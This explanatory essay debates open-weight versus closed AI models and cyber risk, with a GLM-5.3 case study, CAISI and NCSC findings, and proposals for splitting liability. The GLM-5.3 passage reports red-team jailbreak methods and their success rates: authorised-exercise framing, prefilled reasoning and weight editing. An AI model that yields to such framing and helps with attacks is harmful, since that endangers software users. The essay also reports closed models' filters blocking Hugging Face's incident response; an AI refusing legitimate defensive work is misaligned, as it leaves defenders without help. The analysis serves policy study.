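Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases. For an open-weights model that failed a safety test, that would amount to a ban on publishing it. The same test could also produce different results for open and closed versions of one model. A host might pass because it can screen requests and close accounts, while a developer publishing the weights could promise neither. Supporters of open weights might reasonably see this as a rule that favours hosts, but the two versions carry different risks, and giving both the same result would ignore that.

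Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to work, which requires China's cooperation. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it has as much to fear from them as anyone. His reasoning seems plausible for a pandemic but less so for hacking, which governments do themselves.

Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. This is a good reason to look at the evidence instead of trusting either.

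### GLM-5.3

A test case came within weeks, when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai wanted smaller security teams and open-source developers to have advanced defensive tools, and that it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

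In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic and compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders in April. Those defenders had used their head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

Blanco reports that, on known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, never did. On these tests, GLM-5.3 therefore added real marginal risk over the open model it replaced.

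The researchers also tried three ways to get past the safeguards. Telling the model that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise worked 64% of the time, and writing the start of its reasoning for it worked 92% of the time. The edited copy described earlier complied every time. None of these methods worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place, partly because outsiders cannot edit the weights of a model on Anthropic's servers, regardless of how well Anthropic has trained it to refuse. The editing also has to be done only once. Other developers published edited copies of GLM-5.3 within days of its release, so later users did not have to spend the $4,400.

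The safeguard tests ran no code, so they measured whether the model would help with an attack but not whether the attack would have worked. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the results, but other testers found much the same level of ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work and placed it about four months behind the best American models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw it complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model.

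These tests show what the model can do, but not how much harm it has caused. In early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence of change more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. He thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. A wave of critical software flaws, which some people called "Black October", then became public. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view, though nervously, and admitted that "fine" undersold a period of expensive and difficult repairs. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step. An attacker with a Firefox flaw, for example, still has to get people to visit a harmful website.

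According to Blanco, Lambert also argues that public records link most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models. Risky Biz's *Open weight model advances make the Mythos debate moot* describes one, in which a single hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. But using a closed model leaves more records. The host can search its logs for an attacker, whereas someone who runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine leaves no log with Z.ai. Closed models would therefore make up most of the known cases even if attackers used both kinds equally.

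### What attackers used in the autumn

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The NCSC blamed hacking frameworks that let AI agents carry out attacks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The frameworks, originally meant for authorised security testing, made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses and gave typical attackers no ability they could not already get.

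The rise began around the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the model caused it, because the frameworks were spreading too. In the findings Martin describes, the NCSC did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resold access. Attackers who can use either will switch if one becomes harder to get, so restricting only open models might achieve less than its supporters hope. However, a host can close a resold account the day it discovers it, while nobody can revoke access to a model that has already been downloaded.

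Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, expected attackers to avoid relying heavily on closed models, because specialist teams monitor and block them there. The finding about resold access also complicates this argument, since it suggests that some attackers accept the risk or pass it to the reseller. Saxe's more general case for wide access is stronger. Defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. He thinks the most important factor is who adopts the new tools and how fast.

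Open weights can help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. When Hugging Face investigated, its questions about the attack set off closed models' security filters, so it used an open model, according to a Newsroom America report on the open-model debate (2026). A verified-access programme might have solved the problem, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

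Neither a single incident nor an increase in attacks can show whether openness helps defenders more than attackers on balance. Amodei wants tests before release to settle the question. Those tests can measure what a model can do, but not how quickly hospitals and small companies will install security patches, which affects the balance at least as much.

### When nobody can find the user

The essay on dri.es, which divides blame between developers and users according to what each controls, proposes dividing legal duties the same way. It also proposes duties for the organisations in between. Repositories would be responsible for where files came from and whether anyone had tampered with them. Companies that build products would be responsible for what the model can reach and which actions need a person's approval. The essay compares this to road safety, where carmakers must meet safety standards,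 drivers need licenses, and a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk driver.

In the hearing-laboratory example, the stranger who cloned the company director's voice is most to blame, but the police may never find him. He ran the model on his own computer, so he also decided what it could reach and whether to keep a log. He was therefore responsible for two of the essay's layers of control.

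Heavier penalties would not help much. If such a fraud brings in $50,000 and the police catch 1 fraudster in 20, the penalty has to exceed $1 million before the expected loss is greater than the gain. Few fraudsters could pay that, and those outside the country might never have to.

A court could instead make the developer pay, since the developer can be found and had the last chance to withhold the weights. But a developer who cannot see or stop individual uses can reduce this liability only by testing before release or by not publishing. A large company might buy insurance, but a university would probably keep the model closed, and then the hearing-aid engineers could not use it either.

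If responsibility follows control, a host that keeps control of a voice model must answer for the requests it allows, but a developer who publishes the same model gives up control and might claim to have given up responsibility too. The principle works only if developers who choose to publish are responsible for the foreseeable results of losing control. The essay holds developers responsible for the decision to release, but does not say how much of a missing user's share of the responsibility they should bear.

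The essay makes an exception for the worst dangers. A government could block a release if there were clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The essay found no public evidence by July 2026 that an open model had crossed this threshold, but predicted that one eventually would. Whether the police could find the user later would matter little in such a case, because punishment would not undo mass deaths. The second condition is harder to meet, because an American order could have stopped an American company from publishing a model like GLM-5.3 but would not have stopped Z.ai.

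Voice fraud falls below the threshold because the essay excludes fraud and ordinary abuse. The developer could therefore publish the model after testing it, and the director's company would bear the loss unless someone else still had a chance to prevent it. The company's bank had that chance, and a law could require banks to hold an unusual payment until someone at the company had confirmed it through a known number. That check would work whichever model the stranger had used.
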